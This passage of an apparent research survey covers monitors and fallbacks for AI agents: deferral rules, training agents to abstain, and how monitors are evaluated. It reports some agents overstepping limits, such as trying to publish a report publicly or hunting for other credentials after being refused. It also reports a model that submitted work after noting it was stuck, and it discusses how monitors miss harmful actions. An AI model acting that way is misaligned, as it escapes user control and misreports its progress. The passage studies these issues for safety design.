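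The gains were small on two sets of questions where the intervention was weak, with the same model answering again using a calculator or a search tool. Regret fell from 0.423 to 0.394 on school arithmetic and from 0.436 to 0.417 on questions that require several facts, though the “several facts” difference could be chance. Intervention value also adds little when the helper is always right. With a wrong answer worth −0.5 and a handover penalty of 0.1, the helper is worth 0.9 in every state, while continuing is worth 1 − 1.5*p*, where *p* is the probability of failure. The monitor should then hand over whenever *p* exceeds one in fifteen, so it needs only a good failure score. This applies to designs that assume an infallible person, such as those of DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju.

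### When an accurate warning does harm

An override can also damage a run that was going well. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to read an agent's steps and predict failure. When it compared a step from a failing run with one from a successful run on unseen tasks, it gave the failing run's step the higher chance of failure in 94 per cent of pairs, pooled over three agents. When the predicted chance of failure passed 0.6, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning.

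On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the critic helped none of the three agents. For one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, the success rate fell from 64 to 38 per cent and the share of questions left unanswered rose from 3 to 46 per cent. The damage came early, in runs where the agent would otherwise have answered correctly within its first two steps. In one example, an agent had the right answer to a question about the cast of *Scream 2*, but the critic objected. The agent began to search, the critic objected to the searches too, and the agent used up its steps without answering.

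A better critic would not have changed much. Another agent, Qwen-3-8B, succeeded 57 per cent of the time when left alone, 49 per cent with interventions at random moments and 51 per cent with the critic's interventions. The best of six thresholds gave 54 per cent. A perfect critic that intervened only in runs bound to fail would have raised success by 4 to 8 percentage points, depending on the agent. Running the agent twice and always picking the better answer would have added 7 to 11 points, but this does not work for actions that cannot be undone.

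Vasudev and colleagues derive a condition for when such a system is worth having. Let *p* be the share of tasks that fail without the intervention. Suppose the intervention recovers a share *r* of those failures and disrupts a share *d* of the successes. The success rate then changes by

*pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*

This is positive when *p*(*r* + *d*) > *d*, which gives the condition

*p* > *d*/(*r* + *d*)

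A 50-task pilot on ALFWorld gave a recovery rate *r* of 0.12, a disruption rate *d* of 0.56 and a failure rate *p* of 0.89. The intervention should help, because *p* exceeds the threshold *d*/(*r* + *d*) = 0.56/0.68 = 0.82. Out of 100 tasks, it would recover about 10.7 of the 89 failures and disrupt about 6.2 of the 11 successes, a net gain of 4.5 tasks. If the agent failed on only half its tasks, the same recovery and disruption rates would lower its success rate by 22 percentage points. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best version of the intervention raised Qwen's success rate from 5.8 to 8.6 per cent.

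The condition is simple arithmetic, so its practical value depends on how well a pilot estimates the rates. At a success rate of 11 per cent, each run of the 50 tasks gives only five or six successes for estimating *d*. If *r* had been 0.06 instead of 0.12, the threshold would have been 0.90 and the conclusion would have been reversed. Some of the paper's other counts are also hard to reconcile. For MiniMax it lists 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions, which would leave the success rate almost unchanged, so those counts cannot describe the runs in which that rate collapsed.

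These results are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues because the interventions differ. After a warning or a rollback, the same agent still has to finish the task, with an objection in its context and fewer steps left, whereas after a handover a more capable model finishes it. Zhang and colleagues also tried asking the agent to reconsider or replan, in four trials of eight states each, and this beat continuing in only one of the 32 states. The two measures also have different uses, since a designer can use the condition on *p* to decide whether an intervention is worth installing for a given agent and type of task, while the monitor can use the advantage to decide whether to intervene in the present state.

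Helping the same agent can work if a monitor chooses when to do it. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, ran an agent with outdated or missing descriptions of its surroundings, then continued from the same point with and without a fresh look at the room. They used these pairs to train a monitor to predict the chance of success without the fresh look, *s*₀, and with it, *s*₁. The monitor computes a rescue score, (1 − *s*₀)*s*₁, and subtracts a harm score, *s*₀(1 − *s*₁), multiplied by a penalty λ. If *s*₀ is 0.6 and *s*₁ is 0.8, the scores are 0.32 and 0.12. With λ = 1 the result is 0.20, which equals the gain in the chance of success. A designer who particularly wants to avoid breaking runs that would have succeeded could set λ = 3, which makes the result −0.04, so the monitor would leave the agent alone.

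On 300 test episodes, the monitor raised the success rate from 70.3 to 73.3 per cent, a gain of nine episodes, and never interrupted an agent whose information was correct. The researchers had inserted a fault in most of those episodes, so the gain in ordinary use could be smaller.

### Whether to hand over now or later

The training data in Zhang and colleagues' study compare handing over now with letting the agent run to the end, but in practice a monitor that lets the agent continue can still switch one step later. This kind of decision is called an optimal stopping problem. At each step, the monitor either stops by handing over control or accepts some loss to see what happens next.

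Shaikh first works out the rule for a model that ignores the chance to decide later. Let *b* be the model's estimated chance of success, *s* the stronger model's, *n* the number of steps left and *k* the cost of each. A handover costs *c* + (1 − *s*)*L* on average, and finishing alone costs *nk* + (1 − *b*)*L*. Handing over is cheaper when

*b* < *s* − *c*/*L* + *nk*/*L*

In his simulation, *s* is 0.9, *c* is 0.15, *L* is 1 and each of the 40 steps carries a penalty of 0.002. The threshold starts at 0.83 and falls to 0.75. Since the model begins with a 0.60 chance of success, this rule hands over 62 per cent of questions at the first step.

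Waiting is usually better here because each extra step adds a loss of only 0.002. Suppose *b* is 0.60 and one more step will move it to either 0.90 or 0.30 with equal probability. Handing over now incurs a loss of 0.25. After waiting, the model would answer alone if *b* rose, with an expected loss of 0.10, and hand over if it fell, with a loss of 0.25. The average is 0.175, or 0.177 including the step. Shaikh calculates the best policy backwards from the last step. Before that step, the policy hands over only if *b* falls below a threshold that rises from 0.02 to 0.08. At the last step, the threshold is 0.75. This policy handed over 40 per cent of questions and got 96.0 per cent right, while the rule that ignores later decisions handed over 68 per cent and got 93.4 per cent right. When the loss per step is ten times larger, the best policy hands over at once.

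These figures come from simulation. The revised version of August 2026 adds a first test with real models and leaves the theory unchanged. A small coding model that could hand over to a large one midway reached about 75 per cent accuracy, while the two models together generated 30 per cent fewer tokens than in a system that decided whether to hand over only after the small model had finished. The count weights tokens from both models equally, so it does not measure cost. The test confirmed two of Shaikh's three predictions, but it used one constant threshold, so the calculated schedule remains untested on real models.

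Waiting uses only computation in Shaikh's setting, but a medical treatment changes the patient's condition. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2021) compares deferring to a clinician now with deferring one step later, allowing for further deferrals after that. The method defers now when it is likely enough that doing so will improve the long-term result by enough to justify the clinician's time.

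They illustrate the difference with an artificial task of eight states, in which one state carries a penalty of 5 and every other state earns 1. The learned policy makes its mistakes in three states that look harmless but lead towards the penalty. A rule based only on the immediate reward does not defer in those states, and defers only once the penalty has arrived. The table gives the average total reward in four tests, with the share of decisions deferred in brackets.

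| Test | Learned policy alone | Expert alone | Defers on immediate reward | Defers on long-term result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial task | −1.8 | 5.5 | 5.6 (100%) | 8.0 (51%) |
| Diabetes simulator | 13.2 | 34.2 | 36.8 (41%) | 36.9 (40%) |
| HIV records, first case | 5.8 | 14.1 | 9.7 (53%) | 14.8 (34%) |
| HIV records, second case | 3.3 | 5.6 | 4.6 (34%) | 8.8 (46%) |

Looking ahead made little difference in diabetes, where the effect of an insulin dose shows quickly, but much more in HIV, where the wrong drugs can lead to a resistant virus over years. The combination also clearly beat the expert in every test except the first HIV case, presumably because the learned policy was better in some states. However, the experts were computer policies or standard treatments, and no clinician took part in the decisions.

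So whether to wait depends on what harm the delay could do. Even with language-model agents, intervening late can do more harm than intervening early. When Vasudev and colleagues allowed rollbacks only after the fifth step, Qwen's HotPotQA result rose slightly, from 51 per cent with the ordinary critic to 53 per cent. On the household tasks, the same delay cut Qwen's success rate to 4.3 per cent, below the 5.8 per cent it achieved with no critic at all.

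### Outcomes that nobody observed

An obvious objection is that designers seldom know what would have happened if the other policy had acted. They can reset a simulated environment such as ALFWorld to test the alternative, but they can't undo an agent's effects on a street, a patient or a customer who has read the wrong email. Research on learning to defer largely avoided this problem because a model and an expert can both label the same stored photograph without changing anything. When an agent acts in the world, ordinary records contain only the outcome of the action it took.

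One answer is to learn from those records anyway, as *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) does for decisions that either a person or a program could take. It uses people's past choices and the reward that followed each one. The danger is that something missing from the records influenced those choices. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement with Human-AI Teams* (2023) warns that this is likely wherever people made the decisions, as in health records, and tries to learn a policy that tolerates such hidden influences.

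Suppose operators take over a delivery robot at a crossing when they hear a siren, but the log doesn't record sound. Takeovers end badly 10% of the time, compared with 2% for crossings the robot makes alone. A monitor trained on this log would learn that takeovers are harmful, even if the robot would have failed 30% of the time when left alone near a siren.

Joshi and colleagues instead use records to build a model of how patients respond, then use it to calculate the results of treatments that nobody gave. To allow for error, they draw many models that fit the data. With only one model, the result in the first HIV case fell from 14.8 to 9.3, which suggests that it depends heavily on the model. A hidden influence on the doctors' choices would bias this method's results too.

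A system can also learn while in use. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a language model that can pass cases to human experts, where feedback arrives late and only for the cases it passes on. Such a system gets no feedback on the types of case it always keeps, so it must sometimes defer one to check whether keeping them is right. Alternatively, a designer can switch the monitor on for a random half of runs and compare the two halves. This measures the monitor's average advantage without any replay and, with enough runs, its advantage in each type of situation. It does not show how many runs the monitor rescued and how many it harmed. A rise in success from 60 to 80 per cent could mean that the monitor rescued 20 runs in a hundred and harmed none, or that it rescued 40 and harmed 20. Random assignment is also acceptable only where either choice is tolerable, which rules out many of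 the situations that matter most.

Where replay is possible, it need not take very much computation. Zhang and colleagues found that trying both the handover and letting the agent continue took about twice as long as only letting it continue. In a separate test with four possible actions, they kept 92 per cent of the benefit while running only a quarter of the extra trials, choosing those where the monitor's predictions were least certain.

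Some fallbacks can be evaluated without being tried. A car's monitor can use the stopping-distance formula to calculate whether braking now will avoid the obstacle, and a Simplex designer who has worked out the recoverable set knows which states the fallback can recover from. The objection is much more serious when the fallback is a person or a course of treatment, because no formula predicts the result and nobody can safely repeat the situation to find out.

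## The case for training the agent to choose its own fallback

An agent in training can attempt the same task dozens of times, continuing in some attempts and giving up in others. Researchers can then compare the outcomes of the two choices, which records from a street or a hospital don't let them do. Some researchers use this comparison to train the learned policy itself to stop, undo its work or ask for help when it is unlikely to succeed, so that it doesn't need a separate trigger.

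Proponents mainly argue that the agent has the most information about its own difficulties. A monitor may see only a coding agent's commands, while the agent's calculations also reflect which approaches it considered and how well each fitted the problem. Falling back can also take skill. An agent that is halfway through changing a database has to work out what to restore, and a monitor that only stops the agent leaves the change half-finished.

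### Why rewarding success teaches guessing

Reinforcement learning for language models usually gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for anything else. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, point out that an attempt with even a small chance of success therefore earns more on average than any safe alternative. If a task has a 5 per cent chance of success, an attempt earns 0.05 on average, while admitting defeat earns nothing. Training therefore favours the attempt, however much damage a failure would do.

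Automatic checks can penalise an agent for stopping when the user wanted it to. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a web browser for simulated users. One user hiring a freelancer wanted to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent anything. The agent stopped before sending the offer and the user rated it five out of five, but the task's checker recorded a failure. Stops that users had requested accounted for 11.2 per cent of the cases in which agents lost marks. An agent trained on such a checker would learn to send the offer without waiting for the user to confirm the price.

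The natural remedy is to reward falling back less than success but more than error. Let *c* now stand for this reward, instead of the cost of switching. If success earns 1 and error earns 0, the agent should attempt a task only when its chance of success exceeds *c*, a threshold like the one in Chow's rule. *TIAR* (2026) shows that a common scheme, which gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong one, fixes this threshold at 50 per cent. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a language model can give up at any token, and the designer adjusts the fixed reward for giving up to control how often the model does so.

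### Why agents learn to give up every time

Arora and colleagues used SafeMaze, a task in which a small neural network moves through a maze, to show how badly this remedy can work. Reaching the goal within 50 steps counts as success, reaching a safe square counts as falling back, and hitting a wall or running out of time counts as an error. The goal is always reachable, but falling back is much easier because a clear passage leads to the safe square.

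With a fallback reward of 0.1, the network stopped retreating and kept making many errors. At 0.2, it still succeeded sometimes but soon stopped improving. At all tested rewards of 0.3 or more, it learned to retreat every time and never reached the goal.

The network's success rate was about 0.2 at the start, so with a fallback reward of 0.4, retreating was initially the better choice. But the more often it retreated, the less it practised the maze. Standard training methods also weight each outcome by how often it occurs, so once almost every attempt ends in a retreat, a rare success barely changes the network. Arora and colleagues prove that the training signal shrinks towards zero as any one outcome becomes certain. A bonus for varied actions, a common way to encourage exploration, did not prevent the collapse into retreating.

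Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, found the same problem in an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. A reward of 0.05 for declining to answer led it to decline 99.9 per cent of questions. The starting point seems to matter, because when the agent had first learned from a stronger model's examples, rewards of 0.2 to 0.8 caused no such collapse, although they cut its accuracy from 55 per cent to between 43 and 49 per cent. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives a similar collapse mathematically, but acknowledges that some researchers have made three-level rewards work.

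One option is to adjust the reward during training. Zhang, Fan and colleagues rewarded the agent more for declining questions that an earlier version of it usually got wrong. Their best setting kept accuracy at 53 per cent, and 66 per cent of the answers the agent gave were right, up from 56 per cent. However, they show stable behaviour over only 90 training steps. When Arora and colleagues tied the fallback reward to a model's current success rate on mathematics problems, the model at first fell back on about 30 per cent of them. Around step 850, it abruptly stopped falling back on almost all of them.

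### The GracefulRL objective

Arora and colleagues' own method, GracefulRL, keeps the three outcomes but changes what training maximises. For each task, the objective is:

(1 − *c*) log P(success) + *c* log(1 − P(error))

The first term rewards success, and the second rewards any outcome other than an error. An agent that always falls back gets a constant reward of *c* under the ordinary scheme. But under this objective, its chance of success is zero, so the first term falls without limit. An agent that always makes errors makes both terms fall without limit.

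The logarithm also gives more weight to improvements when success is unlikely. Raising the chance of success from 1 to 2 per cent adds at most 0.01 to the ordinary expected reward, but it adds 0.69 to log P(success), as much as raising the chance from 40 to 80 per cent.

The agent attempts each task many times. Each success receives a weight of (1 − *c*) divided by the number of successes. Each attempt without an error, including the successes, also receives *c* divided by the number of such attempts. Suppose *c* is 0.4 and 32 attempts produce 1 success, 25 fallbacks and 6 errors. Ignoring a smoothing constant, the success receives 0.6/1 + 0.4/26 = 0.615 and each fallback receives 0.4/26 = 0.015. The success counts 40 times as much as a fallback, compared with 2.5 times under the ordinary scheme.

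If every attempt fails, only the second term has an effect, and it teaches the agent to fall back. That is appropriate if the task is beyond the agent's ability, but not if the agent could learn it with more practice. When the chance of success is 1 per cent, 32 attempts will all fail about 72 per cent of the time. GracefulRL collapsed in SafeMaze when *c* was 0.8 and the network made only 16 or 32 attempts per update, though it kept some successes with 64. The proof that the signal survives applies to exact averages, not to small samples like these.

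### Results on mathematics problems

Arora and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, at five values of *c* at once. Each problem ended with an instruction that matched its value of *c*, ranging from always attempt an answer (*c* = 0) to "Be quite careful and avoid guessing" (*c* = 0.8). A correct answer counted as success and "I don't know" as the fallback.

On AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, the most cautious instruction cut the error rate from 79.1 to 8.9 per cent, while the success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. On most of the problems it would have got wrong, the model instead admitted that it could not solve them. It was also more cautious on unanswerable questions in subjects such as history and medicine, although it had trained only on mathematics.

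The model was still less cautious than *c* = 0.8 implies. It made errors on 79.1 per cent of problems at the optimistic setting, so it can have solved at most 21 per cent there and 18 per cent at the cautious setting. At most two-thirds of its answers at the cautious setting were therefore right, a lower share than if it had answered only when it had at least an 80 per cent chance of success. Under the ordinary three-level reward, the trained model scored at most 0.76, while declining every problem would have scored 0.80.

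Part of the reason may be that AIME is hard, but the objective also permits some attempts that are unlikely to succeed. Suppose every attempt at a task has the same chance of success, *s*, and this is below *c*. An agent that maximizes expected reward would never try, but one that maximizes GracefulRL's objective would try in a share (1 − *c*)/(1 − *s*) of cases, which is 22 per cent when *s* is 0.1 and *c* is 0.8. A designer therefore can't set *c* just by working out how bad errors and fallbacks are, and has to adjust it by looking at results.

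Either way, *c* is a fixed preference that comes from the designer or the prompt. The agent learns how likely it is to succeed, but not how bad an error would be for the person it works for. If the prompt sets *c*, anyone who can edit the prompt can make the agent reckless. The method partly accounts for the fallback's own risks, because an agent that hits a wall on the way to the safe square scores zero. But the designer must decide which outcomes count as safe. If stopping in a traffic lane earns the same *c* as waiting at the kerb, a delivery robot will learn to treat them as equally good.

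### Comparison with a trained confidence score

The main alternative in these tests, RLCR, trains a model to state its confidence alongside its answer. The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that number and the stated confidence. A wrong answer therefore scores −0.81 at a confidence of 0.9 and −0.01 at a confidence of 0.1. The designer then sets a confidence threshold below which the system withholds the answer. GracefulRL achieved more successes at lower error rates than RLCR did at any threshold, with both 1.7-billion and 4-billion-parameter models.

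This is good evidence for GracefulRL as a whole, but weaker evidence that an agent should choose its own fallback. RLCR used a standard training method, so GracefulRL's advantage may come from its logarithms. During RLCR training, the larger model's accuracy peaked early and then declined while its calibration kept improving. The smaller model gave only three confidence values on the training problems (0, 0.1 and 0.2), so a threshold had few distinct values to separate. Arora and colleagues suggest that a logarithmic objective might preserve RLCR's accuracy too, but leave that test to future work.

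### Results in Minesweeper

Minesweeper is a closer match to an agent's work, because each move is irreversible and changes what the agent knows. The player reveals squares on a grid, and each safe square shows how many mines are next to it. Clearing every safe square counted as success, hitting a mine as an error, and running out of turns without hitting a mine as the fallback. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on puzzles that took 8 turns and tested it on 500 that took 12.

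| Training method | *c* | Cleared the board | Hit a mine | Fell back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0 | 67.4% | 17.0% | 15.6% |
| GracefulRL | 0.25 | 66.0% | 13.4% | 20.6% |
| GracefulRL | 0.5 | 77.4% | 6.0% | 16.6% |
| GracefulRL | 0.75 | 73.6% | 5.6% | 20.8% |
| Ordinary three-level reward | 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At *c* = 0.5, the model hit fewer mines and also cleared more boards. Arora and colleagues suggest that careful play leads to positions that make the board easier to finish. The model trained only on success hit most of its mines late in the game, when it was running out of turns and a risky guess was the only way left to earn a reward. A coding agent near the end of its budget could have the same incentive, but the researchers did not test coding agents or long tasks.

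### How often deployed agents ask

First-hand data on deployed agents come mainly from coding. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic trains Claude Code to ask questions when a task is ambiguous. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Of its stops, 35 per cent were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 13 per cent to clarify a vague request, 12 per cent to ask for missing access and 11 per cent to get approval before acting. Most of these requests concern information or preferences that only the user has, whereas GracefulRL trains agents to admit when they are unable to do a task.

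Independent logs are less favourable. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from developers who had agreed to publish them. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3 per cent of turns, while users interrupted it in about 4.5 per cent and corrected or rejected its work after another 46 per cent. They note that the agent stopped much less often than Anthropic had reported. The volunteers were early adopters working on public code, so these figures may not hold for other users. A correction also doesn't prove that the agent should have asked, because people often know what they want only after seeing a first attempt.

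Whether an agent asks about the right thing matters more than how often it asks. In Li and colleagues' browser tests, only 24 per cent of the agents' 609 questions were about a requirement the user had left out. Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask a question was not enough to restore the performance it lost when users described tasks in their own words.

### When the agent misjudges its need for help

An agent that misunderstands a task may, for the same reason, fail to notice that it needs help. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* by removing or muddling three to five essential details in each of 300 programming and database tasks. The agent could put questions to a simulated person, who answered only those about the affected details. Most of the gaps became apparent only after the agent had started work.

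With all the details supplied, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 91 per cent of the database tasks within three tries. When it had to decide what to ask, it completed 39 per cent, and the three other models did worse. On the programming tasks, no model completed more than 10 per cent. These scores make the agents' judgement look worse than it is, because an agent that overlooks one gap in the details fails the whole task. An agent with an 80 per cent chance of finding each of four gaps would find them all only 41 per cent of the time. But the best model found only 61 per cent of the gaps in the database tasks, and GPT-5.3-Codex found 14 per cent. All four models have since been superseded.

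The models also failed in different ways. The two GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 often did, but in 45 per cent of one class of failures it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted the work anyway. A better reward might correct this fairly directly, since the agent already has the information it needs. Failure to detect that something is missing is harder to correct, because the agent sees no reason to change course.

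Training helped somewhat. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model with 0.3 points for each question about information that was really missing from a task, deducted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and added a final reward based on the share of gaps it found. After training, the model asked better questions and completed more tasks, and training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks. But the test used only 30 new tasks in each field, and every task had gaps, so it doesn't show whether the model would refrain from asking when nothing was missing.

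Training also depends on a checker that detects errors. If the checker accepts an email with the wrong contract terms, the agent gets full reward for sending it and learns to make that mistake confidently.

Agents can also choose a bad fallback. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. A separate monitor blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes another agent that was refused access and searched for other credentials without asking permission.

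These cases suggest that an independent monitor should constrain the agent's choices. The monitor could be a verified limit or, as in Claude Code, another model. Claude Code's monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but mistaken justification cannot influence it. If the monitor blocks an action, the agent can look for a safer method or ask the user, and repeated blocks return control to the user. Anthropic reports that the monitor still misses some harmful actions, often because it treats a user's vague request as permission.

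Training and monitoring work best together when they fail on different cases. If an agent would take 100 harmful actions without this training, a monitor that misses a tenth of them lets 10 through. If training prevents 80 of those actions and the monitor misses a tenth of the rest, 2 get through. But if the remaining 20 are also the hardest to detect, the monitor may miss far more than a tenth of them.

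Training should also count a blocked action as an error, so that the agent doesn't come to depend on the monitor the way Phan and colleagues' pendulum controllers depended on their shield.

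## How monitor-and-override designs are tested

Different tests can give very different estimates of the share of an agent's harmful actions that a monitor misses. A monitor can perform very well on recordings of old runs and still make the agent worse once its alarms take effect.

### From recordings to public roads

Designers test monitors in five main ways.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves out |
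|---|---|---|
| Alarm accuracy on recorded runs | Whether alarms fall on the runs that failed, and how early | What an override would have achieved |
| Simulation with the override active | Whether the whole system does better with the monitor | Whatever the simulator gets wrong |
| Replay of alternatives from the same state | Whether an override beats continuing at that moment | Anything nobody can restore, such as a patient |
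| Hardware trials | The effect of real delays, sensor noise and physical contact | Rare failures, because trials are few |
| Monitored deployment | The rate of harm in ordinary use | The monitor's own contribution, unless some runs go without it |

In a **closed-loop test**, the monitor's decisions affect what happens next, which cannot happen in a test on a recording. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm while a delivery robot is halfway across a road, and the recording shows the robot reaching the far pavement. The test on the recording counts one false alarm, but in a closed loop the robot would have stopped in a traffic lane.

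Recorded runs give every monitor exactly the same inputs. *Completion at the Boundary (CaB)* (2026) therefore first uses a shared set of them to compare methods for deciding when an agent has finished one subtask and should switch to the next. It then runs the agent with switching turned on.

Tests on recorded runs also miss the effects of a slow monitor's delay on the robot. Seligmann and colleagues scored competing methods on recordings because those methods were too slow to run live. They note that extra delay can itself push a robot into unfamiliar states.

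### What to measure

The usual measure of alarm accuracy is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a designer can't use it to predict how often the monitor will raise an alarm in use.

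Detection delay is the time from the start of a failure to the alarm. The alarm needs to come while the fallback can still help. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) restored simulated robot arms to saved moments of their runs and tried different responses from each. In 33 of one policy's 66 failures, a scripted recovery had at least an even chance of success at some point. The last such moment came at a median of step 64 out of 220. A monitor that counted the steps since the arm last made progress raised its alarm at step 133 on average. Random alarms would also have come too late in about 73 per cent of recoverable failures, so the monitor's alarms were late partly because the chance of recovery disappeared early.

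*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) defines the override rate as the share of time steps in which an intervention is active. This doesn't show the number of handovers, so designers should count those too when the fallback is a person. Task success is the share of runs in which the agent completes the task. The harm rate is the share of runs in which someone or something is harmed, or the number of such incidents per hour or mile. Designers should measure it separately from task success because a robot can deliver its parcel and still injure a cyclist on the way.

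A bad system can score well on any one of these measures. A robot that never leaves the kerb causes no harm on the road but makes no deliveries. One that calls an operator at every step may succeed every time but saves no labour. A monitor can rank failures well and still do damage, as Vasudev and colleagues' critic did.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposed measuring the hazard a monitor removes (safety gain), the hazard that remains (residual hazard) and the performance lost (availability cost). *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies these measures to a system that finds runways in camera images. If a monitor rejects 90 of 100 dangerous images and 45 of 900 safe ones, its safety gain is 0.90, its residual hazard 0.10 and its availability cost 0.05. A monitor that rejected every image would score perfectly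 on the first two measures, but its availability cost would be 1.00.

### Why most alarms can be false

When failures are rare, even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose an agent makes 100,000 decisions, of which 100 would lead to failure. The monitor detects 95 per cent of the failures and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the other 99,900 decisions. It therefore raises 95 true alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 9 per cent of its alarms are correct.

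*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors that predict unethical behaviour by agents, gives the general formula. If π is the share of cases that are bad, *s* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

π*s* / (π*s* + (1 − π)*f*)

Catching all 100 failures would raise the share of alarms that are right only from 8.7 to 9.1 per cent. For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent.

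Whether 9 per cent is good enough depends on the fallback. The delivery robot should wait at the kerb once the risk reaches 3 per cent, but should stop in mid-road only once it reaches 22 per cent.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) found the same effect in detectors of agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector, with an AUROC of 0.879, raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2 per cent of runs contained attacks and the threshold was meant to catch 80 per cent of them. With attacks in 0.1 per cent of runs, only 0.4 per cent of its alerts would be true. Testing with harmless runs that are easy to tell from attacks also makes a monitor look better. At a 2 per cent attack rate, 11.7 per cent of alerts were true when the harmless runs were ordinary ones, but only 3.9 per cent were true when all the harmless runs were hard to tell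 from attacks.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated the losses from false alarms when each alarm stops a robot arm and restarts its task. They counted one reset as equal to ten typical successful runs. In 1,000 attempts by one policy, about 137 would fail, and the monitor that counted steps without progress would catch 121 of them. Stopping each of those runs at step 133 instead of 220 would save 87 steps, or 0.09 resets, for a total of about 11 resets. But the monitor would also interrupt 63 of the 863 successful runs (7.25 per cent). Each false alarm would waste the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, because the arm has to start again, for a total of 78. Overall, acting on the alarms would lose about 67 resets per 1,000 attempts. The monitor would break even at a false-alarm rate of 1.01 per cent. Even a monitor that recognised every failure at the first step would cause a net loss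 if its false-alarm rate exceeded about 3 per cent.

Across 15 combinations of monitor and test set, five measures of accuracy and timing were favourable in 61 of 75 cases. The results did not establish for any of the 15 combinations that acting on the alarms was better than never intervening. These figures apply to failures that only waste time, since every failed run in the study reached its 220-step limit. If a failure could break the arm or injure someone, stopping it would be worth far more than 0.09 resets, and a much higher false-alarm rate could be acceptable.

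### Predicting the task instead of the run

A high AUROC may show only that a monitor can recognise difficult tasks. Suppose a coding agent solves 90 per cent of easy problems and 10 per cent of hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common. A monitor that scores attempts only by whether the problem is hard has an AUROC of 0.90. But it gives every attempt at a given problem the same score, so it can't distinguish successful attempts at that problem from failed ones.

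Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, tested whether this happens with real agents. They used 3,492 attempts by seven language models at 500 software problems, or "issues", from SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark. Each model tried each issue once, and 994 attempts failed. They trained monitors, mostly simple text classifiers, to predict failure from an agent's reasoning, commands and results. They compared the monitors with scores that used nothing from the run. The difficulty score was the share of 16 other models that failed the issue, and the model score was the model's failure rate on other issues. The table gives the AUROC on the 2,840 attempts still in progress at step 20.

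| Score | All pairs of attempts | Pairs on the same issue |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the issue | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Which model is running | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Difficulty and model together | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Monitor reading the last 8 steps | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Monitor reading every step so far | 0.63 | 0.61 |

The difficulty score does so well because 99.66 per cent of the 494,109 pairs compare attempts at different issues. On pairs from the same issue, the monitors did better than chance but worse than a score based only on which model was running. When the weaker model had succeeded and the stronger one had failed, the monitors ranked the pair correctly only 42 per cent of the time. So they had largely learned to recognise the weaker models, even though they were not given the models' identities.

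When a monitor's score was added to difficulty and model identity as predictors, the change in overall AUROC was statistically equivalent to zero, within a margin of 0.02, in all 18 versions tested. The test within issues is more informative because same-issue pairs contribute very little to the overall AUROC, and it also showed no benefit. For the monitor that read every step, the change within issues was −0.011, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.024 to 0.002.

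The difficulty score isn't a practical alternative to a monitor, because it needs other models' results on the same issue. The monitors were also fairly basic, although a small fine-tuned language model did no better. Still, the study shows that an AUROC measured across many tasks is poor evidence that a monitor can detect trouble in the current run.

The right fallback depends on why the agent failed. If the issue is very hard, the agent should stop or ask a person. If the model is too weak, a stronger one should take over, and if the run went badly, the agent should try again. In the hypothetical case above, 90 per cent of failures are on hard problems, where a second try works only one time in ten. A monitor that recognises difficulty would trigger retries mainly on those problems, where they are least likely to help.

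Shi and Assunção also found little benefit in choosing a different model for each issue. The best model solved 76.8 per cent of issues, while 86.8 per cent were solved by at least one of the seven models. Chance alone would produce a gap about that large, so it is weak evidence for switching models. A program that chose the most promising model for each new issue gained only 0.41 percentage points over always using the best one. Giving every failed issue to one fixed second model gained 6.9 points, mainly because it allowed a second attempt, but this assumed perfect knowledge of which attempts had failed. In separate data with repeated attempts by two older models, 42 per cent of the variation in results came from differences between runs of the same model on the same issue. Retries could therefore help if monitors could identify the bad runs.

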